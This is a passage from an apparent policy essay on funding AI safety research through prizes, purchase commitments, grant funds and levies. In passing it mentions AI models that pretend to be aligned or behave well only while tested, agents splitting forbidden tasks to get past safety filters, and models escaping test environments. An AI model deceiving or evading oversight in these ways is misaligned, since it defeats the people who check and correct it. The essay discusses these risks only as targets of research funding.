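| AI policy | Probably unsuitable, because quality is subjective | None proposed |

The order largely follows how easily a judge could check the result. In AI control, a prize could require a monitor to reach a minimum reliability with limited computing power. It would also need to limit false alarms, or a monitor could win by flagging everything. In interpretability, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already run a small contest, offering $50,000 for finding the trigger they had hidden in a publicly available model. They knew the answer, so they could check any entry.

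Organisers who plant a trigger in a model can tell when somebody has found it, but nobody has a known answer to check against when a model may have developed harmful aims by itself. A prize for finding planted triggers therefore rewards progress on the second problem only if the same methods work on both.

Delaney's verdicts are one writer's judgement, but other organisations are also interested in compute verification. The Institute for Progress recommends prize competitions in this area, funded by philanthropists and run by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also wants two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to set up verification programmes, along with testbeds where outside groups can try out hardware. The philanthropic adviser Longview chose push funding for related work and issued a *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms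 (HEMs)*. These approaches can work together, because a team needs access to suitable chips to compete for a prize.

Delaney also warns that a large prize can draw researchers away from more important problems, which is a serious drawback in a field that is short of people. Delaney's other concern is that prizes depend on publicity, which makes them a poor fit for sensitive subjects. For example, thieves as well as defenders could learn from a public contest to find ways of stealing a model.

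Publicity alone may not bring in good entries. Delaney also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, as OscarD. A reader called Austin replied there that organisers have to seek out entrants, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. Austin also thought the size of the prize mattered less than people assume. In Austin's view, the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten finds good writers, while Open Philanthropy's essay contests, which offered far more money, had disappointing results. Another reader, Chris Leong, answered that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

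The reply about prize size is based on writing contests, which cost little to enter, so it probably doesn't apply to a device that costs $10 million to build. Austin was more hopeful about ambitious schemes, especially purchase commitments.

### What safety prizes have paid for

The Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a competition funded by Schmidt Sciences that offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* lists a deadline of 25 February 2025 and a results date two months later. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that nearly 100 teams or individuals entered. Three winners got $50,000 each and five got $20,000 each. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its results were to evaluate.

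The winners included AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents can resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Another winner, Poser, is a set of 324 pairs of models in which one model is aligned and the other only pretends to be. Researchers can use it to test whether they can identify the pretending model from its internal workings. A third winner, Cybench, measures how well models can hack, and Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had already used it.

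That use is good evidence that the judges chose a valuable benchmark, but not that the prize led anyone to build it. With about 100 entries, an average entrant could expect around $2,500, far less than a few months of a researcher's time would cost. Most entrants must have had other income and other motives, such as publishing a paper. SafeBench may have steered some of them towards safety, but it can't have paid for most of the work.

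The link is weaker still when a funder rewards work that already exists. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes awards totaling $27,000 in July 2026 and $48,000 in September for research on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Harms chose about two dozen researchers, deliberately passing over several of the best-known in favor of people who were not yet established. The largest award, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a method of constructing goals that allow later changes.

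Because such awards go to finished research, they can only change what researchers do next, and only if those researchers expect more awards. Harms accepts this and hopes to make the prizes regular, predictable and large, with more than $60,000 planned for December 2026. At present they average about $3,000 per researcher and one person picks the winners, so planning a year's work around them would be risky.

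Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute both a prize and grants. The $75,000 prize recognised the institute's work on a tournament on existential risk, which had ended in October 2022 and which Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research.

Bounties are small prizes for many separate discoveries, such as ways to make a model behave dangerously. Rethink Priorities studied their use in AI safety in 2023 and favoured a design in which an independent organisation sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and pays anyone who shows that a model crosses one. It expected a trial to cost up to $500,000 and take four months of staff time. The closest earlier programme had produced fewer useful examples than other ways of testing models, although one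 interviewee thought future programmes could do much better.

Rethink Priorities also doubted that bounties would remain worthwhile as models improved, because bounties invite many people to search for dangerous behaviour and may spread what they find. A fund could reduce that risk by admitting only vetted testers, but it would lose some of the unexpected talent that makes bounties attractive.

### Rewards of a billion dollars or more

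Larger prizes could in principle influence the frontier developers, which spend $60 million in a few hours. Delaney considers a grand prize for solving alignment, perhaps worth billions of dollars. The funder would pay it only if a diverse panel of safety researchers was nearly certain of the solution. Delaney doubts that a single prize at the end is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

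*Proposal for an AI Safety Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a prize for producing an aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system with broadly human-level abilities. It builds on AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that funders promise large retrospective payments for good work. The system would have to appear aligned for at least three months, which, according to the post, would indicate alignment but not prove it.

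Three months of good behaviour would not rule out a system that behaves well only while people are testing it. The condition also requires the winner to build a very powerful system before anyone knows whether it is safe. A large enough prize would therefore add to the commercial reward for building it first, which in Gan's model is what makes developers race. It would be safer to reward a method that others can check on existing models, but the judges would then need some reason to believe that it will work on stronger ones.

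Another unsigned reply to Delaney's essay proposes a "Rolling Hindsight prize" that names no target. It would reward whoever had done most to make things go well in each of ten years, starting in 2027. Ten juries would judge each year's contribution, one jury a year over the following decade, and each would award $10 million. The 100 awards would total $1 billion. Payments would start in the second year, peak at $100 million in the eleventh and end in the twentieth.

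Repeated judging would help when the value of work takes years to become clear. If a policy praised in 2028 had failed by 2033, later juries could reward something else. But the long wait would reduce the incentive. A project chosen by all ten juries would receive $100 million, but a team that could earn 26 percent a year elsewhere would value those payments at only about $35 million when it finished the work. The team would also have to guess what ten juries would admire. The reply acknowledges this problem and says the scheme depends on choosing juries whose views are already public or who explain what they would count as success.

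### Promising to buy a product

A purchase commitment, also called an advance market commitment, starts with a specification for a product that doesn't exist yet or that nobody makes in sufficient quantity. The sponsors then sign a binding promise to buy or subsidise a set amount at a set price. Companies develop the product at their own expense, and an independent body checks that it meets the specification. The sponsors pay as buyers take delivery.

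The best-known precedent is a commitment to fund vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which was killing hundreds of thousands of people a year in the 2000s, many of them in countries that couldn't afford a new vaccine. *How to start an advance market commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that governments and philanthropists pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 through Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Makers received a subsidy of $3.50 a dose on their early sales, on top of a price of no more than $3.50 paid by Gavi and the receiving countries. In return, they agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at the unsubsidised price for ten years. The pledge was enough to subsidise about 430 million doses.

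By 2011, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline had developed qualifying vaccines and signed contracts to mass-produce them. According to the forum post, the commitment sped up development and distribution by around five years and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Critics dispute how much of this the commitment caused. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and both companies were far along with their newer versions when the donors made their pledge. Rich countries would have been a profitable market for those vaccines without the pledge. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the price was too high and that the subsidy went to two large drug companies.

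The strongest argument that the purchase commitment had an effect concerns the supply of the pneumococcal vaccine, not its invention. The economist Michael Kremer and colleagues compared that vaccine with one for rotavirus, which poor countries adopted in the same period without a purchase commitment, and found that the pneumococcal vaccine reached them faster. This suggests that the commitment encouraged companies to build factories sooner. But the comparison uses only one other vaccine, whose makers may have had different problems, so it can't show how many years the commitment saved.

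The subsidy's cost per life saved depends on how many of the 700,000 lives were saved because of the commitment. It was about $2,100 if all of them were, and about $21,000 if only a tenth were. Neither figure includes the rest of the price of the vaccines.

Compute verification is the most likely area for a similar purchase commitment in AI safety. Delaney mentions a proposal by the AI Futures Project to modify data centres so that their chips can run AI models but not train them. A fund could promise to buy a set number of the devices this requires.

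Suppose a device costs $30 million to develop and $2,000 per unit to make, and data centres would pay $2,500 for it. The maker would earn $500 a unit and would need to sell 60,000 to recover its development costs. If the example fund added $2,500 for each of the first 10,000 units, the maker would earn $3,000 on each and recover its development costs after selling those 10,000, and the fund would spend $25 million. The contract could also require the maker to sell later units for $2,500, so that it couldn't raise the price once the subsidy ran out.

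The promise in this example is large enough to cover only one maker's development costs. If two companies split the subsidised sales, each would earn $15 million after spending $30 million on development, so a company that expects a rival may not start. The US government dealt with this risk for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 by guaranteeing orders to several companies, so each would have a buyer even if another finished first. The example fund could do the same by guaranteeing 10,000 sales to each of two makers, at twice the cost.

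Demand is a harder problem. Poor countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine but couldn't pay for it, whereas data centre owners have little reason to install a device that stops them from training models. They might do so only if a law or an international agreement required it. The fund would therefore have to buy the devices outright and store them, or promise to buy them only if such a rule is adopted, which would leave the maker with the risk that it never is.

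Carbon removal also lacks natural customers. Frontier, a purchase commitment launched in 2022, promised $925 million for removing carbon dioxide from the air, when buyers had spent only about $30 million on this before then. Its sponsors hope a lasting market will develop. One reader of the forum post wrote that a group was considering a similar commitment for "AI safety credits". Carbon buyers can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but there is no comparable unit of AI safety, so a fund could not be sure what it was buying.

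The dispute over the vaccine suggests that a purchase commitment probably helps most when a product is close to working and needs factories. For a device that exists only as a proposal, the example fund could first pay for prototypes with grants or a prize, then promise to buy the device once it knew what specification and price would be reasonable.

### Paying for inspections by rivals

A prize announced in October 2026 rewards a service rather than an invention. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) helps donors make grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It is offering between $5 million and $20 million to non-government bodies for getting frontier developers to help inspect one another, according to *SFC sets up ISPA prize for mutual review by frontier AI labs* (Yang, 2026), a report by the Chinese outlet DoNews. The inspections cover dangers that arise before release, such as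 theft of a model or its escape from a closed test environment.

Each inspection has three participants. Acting for the public, an independent supervisor starts the inspection and is mainly responsible for it. The supervisor must be a non-government organisation with expertise in auditing AI. It hires a rival developer as a contractor to supply expert staff, computing power and AI tools. The developer under inspection agrees to take part to improve its safety and earn trust. If two developers inspect each other, each inspection needs all three roles.

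The investor Jaan Tallinn has committed at least $5 million and will add up to $5 million more at a ratio of one to two with other funders. If that means one dollar for every two of theirs, they would have to give $10 million to reach the $20 million maximum. Yang's report doesn't name a judge or explain how Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) will divide the money between the participants. For its ordinary grants, SFC can refuse a proposal whose risks seem too great, and it consults a panel of outside organisations that has no binding vote, as its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains.

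The money would matter much more to an auditor than to a developer, so a developer would need other reasons to join. One is that a model that escapes from one company could harm the others. Another is that a rival's engineers may spot weaknesses that an outside auditor would miss. But those engineers may also learn commercial secrets, so the supervisor would have to restrict what they see and what they take back to their own company.

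Under the rule for choosing between instruments, an inspection seems better suited to a grant or an ordinary contract than to a prize. The organisations that could supervise one are few and easy to identify, and they may lack the cash to prepare without payment. But nobody can predict which of them can persuade two competing developers to take part. A prize would reward success at this, and a fund could combine it with a grant to cover the cost of negotiations.

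The fund would also have to define what counts as a completed inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a possible basis. Its four assurance levels range from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checks designed to withstand deception, and it requires auditors to have secure access to the developer's unpublished information. A prize could specify one of these levels and the risks to examine. It should pay the same amount whatever the inspectors find, because a bonus for a clean report would encourage inspectors to overlook faults, and a bonus for each fault would discourage developers from letting inspectors in.

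Developers may soon hire auditors without any prize. Eastmoney's *White House AI task force asks frontier labs to hire outside safety auditors by year end* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the task force's leaders set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to engage outside safety auditors, under a non-binding agreement with the companies. If the companies comply, a fund that pays for standard audits would mostly cover a cost they had already accepted. SFC would add more by paying for help from a rival's engineers and for a supervisor that doesn't depend on the inspected company for its fee, neither of which the agreement appears to include.

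## Running a grant fund for outside researchers

In a typical grant round, the fund publishes a call for proposals, screens the applications, has experts review the best ones, makes the awards, arranges computing power or access to AI models, and collects reports. Three existing funders handle these steps differently.

The AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies announced in 2023, gives outside teams a few hundred thousand dollars each. Its donors are those companies, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The fund totals more than $10 million, but Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* doesn't list how much came from each donor.

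The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million (about $20 million). That was more than the roughly $12 million Coefficient Giving gave to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. New donors, including OpenAI, later raised the total to £27 million.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution puts far more money into a single organisation.

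### Writing the call

A fund can invite researchers it already knows instead of holding an open call. The AI Safety Fund did this for its first round in April 2024, which paid for new ways to test what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Invitations save time, but they miss good teams the fund doesn't know about.

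The AI Safety Fund published open calls for its second round. The biosecurity call, *RFP* (2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Suggested topics included whether a language model could help someone obtain a dangerous virus and how to remove hazardous knowledge from a model so that users can't recover it.

The Alignment Project called for research on much broader questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing harm even when they attempt it, and how to design systems that don't attempt it. It also invited people from other fields who had never worked on alignment. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the project from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

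Funders can also use a call for proposals to build up a subject they think researchers have neglected. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK research agency ARIA and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, offered up to $10 million for work on the safety of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains that most safety tests examine one model at a time, although groups of agents can behave in ways that none of them would alone. For example, agents might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, so that each agent's safety filter lets its piece through.

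Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four research areas and stresses one of them, realistic test environments, because researchers can't easily compare findings in the other three without such environments. It excludes many topics, including the alignment of single agents, purely conceptual work, and simple games with no clear link to real AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's document of the same title describes two tiers of grant: up to $300,000, and $300,000 to $1 million. The $10 million available could pay for ten of the largest projects or 33 at the top of the lower tier.

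A call like this can move a subject forward quickly, because researchers adapt their plans to the money on offer. But some of them will come from other safety work, and the field gains less from them than from newcomers. The donors also gain influence by writing the agenda. The call draws on three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Google DeepMind, which builds agents, thus helped decide which questions about agents were eligible for funding. This is one reason funds need conflict-of-interest rules.

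Some funders also try to exclude work that would happen anyway. The multi-agent funders ask applicants why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they propose to work on. The Challenge Fund, a smaller programme described in UK AISI's *Grants*, is meant for research that would not otherwise occur. Applicants have an obvious incentive to say that their research would not happen without the grant.

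### Screening and review

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out a short first-stage form, with up to 500 words for the research problem, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to tell applicants a week later whether they had reached the next stage. It received over 800 applications, so meeting that schedule would have required judging more than 110 a day.

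Asking for a short form before a full proposal saves applicants a lot of work. If the form takes 10 hours to write and a full proposal takes 80, then 800 teams sending the form and 101 going on to write a full proposal would spend about 16,000 hours in total. Full proposals from all 800 would take 64,000 hours. The difference is nearly 30 years of one researcher's working time. The multi-agent call nevertheless used a single step, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

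According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an application had to pass on all five of its criteria, which were relevance, originality, feasibility, practical use and the strength of the team. This rule is stricter than it looks, because a proposal with a 90 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, has only a 59 percent chance of passing them all.

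The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and gave each team a research sponsor, an expert who spent a few weeks helping to improve the plan and budget. Sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposals, because they might favour projects they had worked on. But they did review the short forms, so they had some influence over which teams reached the panel. A selection board then chose the final 60 projects. The roughly 700 teams that missed the shortlist got no individual feedback, which saved staff time but left those teams with little guidance if they wanted to apply again.

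The AI Safety Fund's second round gave 11 grantees over $5 million, or about $450,000 each on average, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Two of the grantees are Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users, and Morgan State University, which is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The Forum calls the review rigorous but doesn't say who carried it out. The fund received more than 100 proposals, so at most 11 percent succeeded, compared with at most 7.5 percent at the Alignment Project.

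Other funders economise on review in different ways:

- Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked for a one-page summary and promised to review proposals within a week of its deadline, as Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* explains.
- The Foresight Institute screens applications itself every quarter and sends only the strong ones to technical advisers, according to Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*.
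- The research organisation FAR.AI, which had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on, considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated. The *FAR.AI Grant Program* page gives limited capacity for evaluation as the reason.

The way a fund combines its reviewers' scores also affects which ideas it supports. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, a lead investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, other fund managers add their scores, and the average must exceed a threshold between 2.5 and 3. With a threshold of 2.5, an unremarkable project with scores of 3, 3 and 3 would be funded, while one that two reviewers love and a third thinks harmful, with scores of 5, 5 and −3, would be rejected because it averages 2.3. That may be right if the third reviewer has spotted a real danger. But if the objection is only that the idea probably won't work, averaging will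 tend to remove the unusual proposals that a research fund exists to try. A fund could let each reviewer approve one such proposal per round despite its low average.

### Donors and the choice of projects

Developers that pay into a fund could try to steer its grants towards research that suits them. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the Alignment Project's selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects that can go ahead. At the average grant of about £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for around 12 of the 60 projects.

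The timing supports OpenAI's statement, since the institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. But the project's rules don't guarantee it. UK AISI's *How to apply* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, so a donor that joined earlier could have taken part in the review. OpenAI's statement describes only its own grant and doesn't bind other donors or cover later rounds.

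The AI Safety Fund made a similar promise in its 2024 call. It described itself as independent of its funders and said that criticizing them would not disqualify a proposal. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at the time. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the fund's four corporate donors founded, took over. The Forum has not reported any change in how it treats critics, but an applicant who wants to study a donor's failings has more reason to worry than before.

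### Payment, computing power and access to models

UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on agreed milestones. This limits what the institute can lose if a project goes wrong, but the team has to pay its staff before the money arrives. A project with £600,000 for a year spends £50,000 a month. If the institute takes a month to process each report, the team needs up to £100,000 of its own money. A university can usually cover that, but a two-person charity may not be able to. The institute will consider one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

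Schmidt Sciences, which manages the multi-agent call, pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts. A team gets the money at the start of each year, and the next gift depends largely on the team's progress. Upfront payment is easier on a small team's finances, but a researcher can't safely offer a two-year job with only one year of funding. Schmidt Sciences will pay for several years at once if a university's rules require it. It also limits overheads, such as administration and rent, to 10 percent of its grants.

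Both funders let researchers keep the rights to what they produce, though UK AISI requires a free licence to use it. The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call favoured open-source results unless publishing them could cause harm.

Many projects need computing power as much as money. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing from Amazon and credits for using AI models. Schmidt Sciences has offered another group of grantees access to its computing clusters, help from software engineers and credits with frontier model providers, according to a copy of its call for proposals on the grants site Granted AI.

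Credits let a researcher send questions to a model and study the answers, but usually not examine its internal workings, retrain it or test it before release. The AI Safety Fund restricted its first round to models already in use, even though four frontier developers had paid into the fund.

A team with a $600,000 grant can develop a new way to detect deception in a small open model, but it needs a developer's cooperation to test the method on the strongest models. Since developers A, B and C pay into the example fund, the fund could require each of them to provide a set amount of secure access along with its money. The fund should agree on this with them before the first call for proposals, so that researchers know what they can promise.

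### Reports and results

Grantees of the Alignment Project typically have a monthly call with their sponsor and submit a final report. The project's staff compare this report with the outcomes in the grant agreement. If a team can't finish, the institute may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. These checks show whether researchers did what they planned, but a project can meet every milestone without making any AI system safer.

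When the AI Safety Fund made its first grants, it promised to publish the results. The clearest result so far is the Virology Capabilities Test by the research group SecureBio, which examines whether frontier models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that the test and a benchmark for bacterial threats were complete. SecureBio was also one of the 11 grantees in December, for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

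A finished benchmark shows that the money produced something, but not that a developer changed a model because of the test or that SecureBio couldn't have found the money elsewhere. Nobody has published an evaluation of the AI Safety Fund that addresses either point.

No one has published an evaluation of the Alignment Project either, and it would be early for one. The institute announced the first awards in February 2026 and recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it paid for them directly. The 41 shortlisted teams it turned down would make a useful comparison group.

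### The second round that didn't open

When UK AISI announced those awards, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the same, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to check back then. UK AISI later posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants instead.

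The institute doesn't give a reason. The money may have run out. According to the same page, the first round awarded over £27 million, all the funding the project had announced. New donors had allowed it to support more projects at once, but a second round would have needed more donations.

Such a change hurts researchers. A university team that missed the first deadline might have spent months preparing for the summer round, or delayed applying elsewhere. Unsuccessful applicants had also heard that they could revise their proposals and try again. A fund that wants people to change fields has to convince them that it will have money next year as well as this year, so it should announce a second round only after setting aside the money for it. The AI Safety Fund has been more cautious, saying only that it will spend its remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles, without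 giving a date.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution is a nonprofit that started in June 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. Resolution plans to put top researchers in close-knit teams and have AI systems do part of the theoretical work. It would also count finding out why alignment is hard as progress.

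Resolution says its grant has a base of $108 million, and that a further $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It doesn't state the hiring targets or say who will decide whether it has met them.

Making part of the grant conditional keeps Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that a new organisation can't yet use. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Resolution grows enough to need the extra money. If the funder paid all $160 million at the start, there would be a 40 percent chance of leaving $52 million idle, an expected waste of about $21 million. By waiting, it can spend that money on something else if Resolution doesn't grow enough.

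Neither condition depends on what the research finds. That is sensible when nobody can specify the results in advance, and it gives Resolution no reason to exaggerate its findings to release the money. But a hiring condition could encourage it to recruit faster than it should. Resolution pays well above what universities and other nonprofits usually pay, so some of its new staff will probably come from teams that other safety funders support.

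The base of the Resolution grant includes a small budget for grants to outside alignment researchers and for shared services that the field relies on. One large grant can therefore fund several small ones, although Resolution will choose them and may favour work that fits its own approach. Nobody has evaluated the Resolution grant yet, and it is too recent for us to learn much from its results about large grants in general.

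### Many small grants or one large one

Large grants have recently been quicker to arrange than small ones.

| Funder or grant | Size of grant | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, mathematics institute | $10 million | 12 days from first conversation to approval |
| Coefficient Giving, Resolution | $160 million | 6 weeks from first conversation to confirmation |
| Foresight Institute | Usually $10,000 to over $300,000 | Aims for 8 weeks from deadline |
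| UK AISI, Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Up to about 10 weeks, as planned |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | 8 to 10 weeks from deadline as planned; 23 weeks to the announcement |
| AI Safety Fund, biosecurity call | $350,000 to $600,000 | 46 weeks from deadline to the announcement |

The times are not strictly comparable. Teams may have received their awards some time before the public announcement, and the AI Safety Fund changed managers halfway through its round. A funder may also have known the recipient of a large grant for years before they first discussed it, whereas reviewers in a competition have to assess hundreds of strangers.

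Coefficient Giving has also removed steps from its process. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This is faster, but it gives fewer people a chance to notice a mistake. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

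To oversee 60 grantees through monthly calls, a funder has to arrange 60 calls a month, but it loses less than 2 percent of the money if an average-sized project fails. With a single grantee, the same staff can learn far more about the work and can hold back later payments. But they may find it hard to stop paying an organisation that has no other funder, which is Resolution's position at first.

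Small grants let a fund support a wider variety of approaches, so if one fails, others may still succeed. The Alignment Project's 60 grants include one for the nonprofit LawZero's attempt to build a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Others support a study by economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere of how rules and incentives could control AI, and a Stanford team's work on making the results of training more predictable.

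This variety helps less if the projects would all fail for the same reason. Suppose the example fund sets aside $60 million for outside research and makes 100 grants of $600,000. If each project has an independent 1 percent chance of an important advance, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one. Now suppose all 100 projects rely on today's kind of AI model, and there is a 50 percent chance that a new kind will make their work irrelevant. The chance of at least one lasting advance falls to 32 percent. More grants of the same type would do little to reduce that risk, so the fund should check that its projects rest on different assumptions.

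Some problems also need more resources than a small team has. Separate $600,000 grants to small teams can't fund an experiment that needs $5 million of computing power. A large organisation can buy that computing power and hire engineers who have worked at frontier developers. It still needs a developer's permission to use unreleased models, though, and Resolution doesn't plan any large training runs.

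Running 100 small grants would also take a lot of work. At the Alignment Project's rates, the example fund would receive more than 1,300 applications and need to review about 170 full proposals. If three experts each spent four hours on every full proposal, the final review alone would take about 2,000 hours, or more than a year of one person's time.

A mixture would suit the example fund better. It could spend $30 million on 50 small grants, half this year and half next year, with the money for both rounds set aside before the first call. The other $30 million could go to one team working on a problem that needs scale, with $20 million as a base and $10 million once the team has hired the people to use it. A, B and C would give the small grantees and the large team the same secure access to their models, so that a promising method from a small grant could be tested on the systems it is meant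 for.

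## Raising the money

In the example fund, A, B and C each contribute $100 million. Each would rather free ride on the other two.

### Free riding in numbers

Suppose each dollar of shared research saves each of the three developers 50 cents, by preventing accidents and by providing methods they would otherwise have had to develop themselves. Each dollar A contributes is then worth $1.50 to the three companies together, but only 50 cents to A. The table shows A's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

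| Rivals that give $100 million | A gives $100 million | A gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 100 |

A is $50 million better off giving nothing, whatever its rivals do. B and C face the same payoffs, so nobody gives and all three gain nothing. If all three had given, each would have gained $50 million.

A different return would change the problem. A developer that got back more than $1 for each dollar it spent would pay for the research alone, and its rivals would benefit for free. If each dollar spent returned less than 33 cents to each of the three developers, they would lose money even by paying together. The research might still be worth doing for the public's sake, but the public would have to pay for some of it.

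A fund can raise money in six main ways, and they differ in how well they deal with free riding:

| Source | Effect on free riding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts from developers | None | Usually small |
| Pledges that bind only if others join | Removes it among those who sign | One developer can block the deal |
| Public budgets | Moves it from companies to countries | Governments change their priorities |
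| Compulsory levies | Removes it within one jurisdiction | Needs a law, and misses foreign rivals |
| Shares of profit or equity | None, since each company decides for itself | The money may go to other causes |
| Philanthropy | Donors pay and developers ride free | Many donors own AI shares |

Developers make voluntary gifts because these can bring goodwill and closer contact with researchers. But OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project was about 0.02 percent of what the company spent in 2025.

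### Pledges that bind only if others join

A could promise $100 million on condition that B and C sign the same promise. If either refuses, A pays nothing, so signing carries no risk. If both have signed, A's signature decides whether the research happens, and A gains $50 million by signing and nothing by refusing. A can no longer free ride, because the others pay only if A does.

This works less well when the deal can go ahead without everyone. Suppose a fourth developer, D, would also get 50 cents from each dollar, and the pledge takes effect once any three have signed. The three that sign gain $50 million each and the fourth gains $150 million, so each waits for the others. Requiring all four signatures solves this but lets any one developer block the deal.

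The four could instead agree to pay $40 million each if three sign and $100 million each if all four do. D would then gain $60 million by staying out and $100 million by joining. If D refused anyway, the other three would still gain $20 million each, so the research would still go ahead.

For the example fund, a pledge of this kind is the most practical choice, because three companies can agree to it without waiting for a legislature. They should put the money for all three years in a separate account when they sign. Otherwise a company could find a reason to delay its share after its rivals have paid.

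### Public budgets and levies

The public gets much of the benefit of safety research, which is a good reason to pay for it out of taxes. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, proposed a government-backed Global Alignment Fund. Fox estimated that companies, governments, universities and charities were together spending less than $400 million a year on alignment, or under 0.0004 percent of world output.

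The fund would start with the 11 countries that had set up AI safety institutes or promised to. Their economies produced about $60 trillion a year. Fox assumes that research and development takes 3 percent of that output and that governments pay for a fifth of it, which puts government research budgets at about $360 billion. One percent of those budgets would be $3.6 billion, nine times Fox's estimate of existing spending and twice what the main outside funders of AI safety expect to give in 2026.

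Fox's argument for this is partly political. Voters were paying little attention to AI in early 2025, so politicians had little to gain from regulating it. Research against national security threats, by contrast, is cheap and offends few people. Countries without frontier developers might contribute in return for access to models. Fox concedes that alignment may be unsolvable but thinks governments would learn something important from a large effort that failed.

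But countries can free ride as companies do, since a safety method that Germany pays for also protects Japan. Public money can also stop at short notice, as applicants to the Alignment Project found when its second round didn't open.

A compulsory levy applies to every developer under a government's authority. If a law made A, B and C pay $100 million each, they would all end up $50 million ahead, so they might support it. The rate could be low, since a levy of 0.15 percent of sales would raise about $100 million a year from Anthropic alone, at its average rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. A developer in a country without the levy would pay nothing but could still read the research.

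The choice of what to tax also affects safety. A levy on sales raises money but gives developers no reason to be careful, because they pay as much on a safe product as on a dangerous one with the same sales. A levy on the computing power used for training at least makes larger and probably riskier models more expensive. A charge based on risk would do more for safety than either, if anyone could measure the risk.

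### Promises of profits and shares

Companies can also promise money they don't have yet. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), an AI company commits to give away part of its profits if they become enormous relative to the world economy. The expected cost is low when the company makes the commitment, because such profits are unlikely. The money is meant to spread the benefits of AI widely and isn't reserved for safety research.

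Timing is the main obstacle to using a windfall clause for safety. By the time a company earned enough to pay, it would probably already have built the systems that the research was supposed to make safe. If payments started when yearly profits passed 0.1 percent of world output, the threshold would be $118 billion, since world output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic's revenue, before any costs, was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

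Shares can supply money sooner, because a fund can sell them before the company makes a profit. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Mint puts the initial commitment at 846,840,960 shares, slightly under 5 percent of the total.

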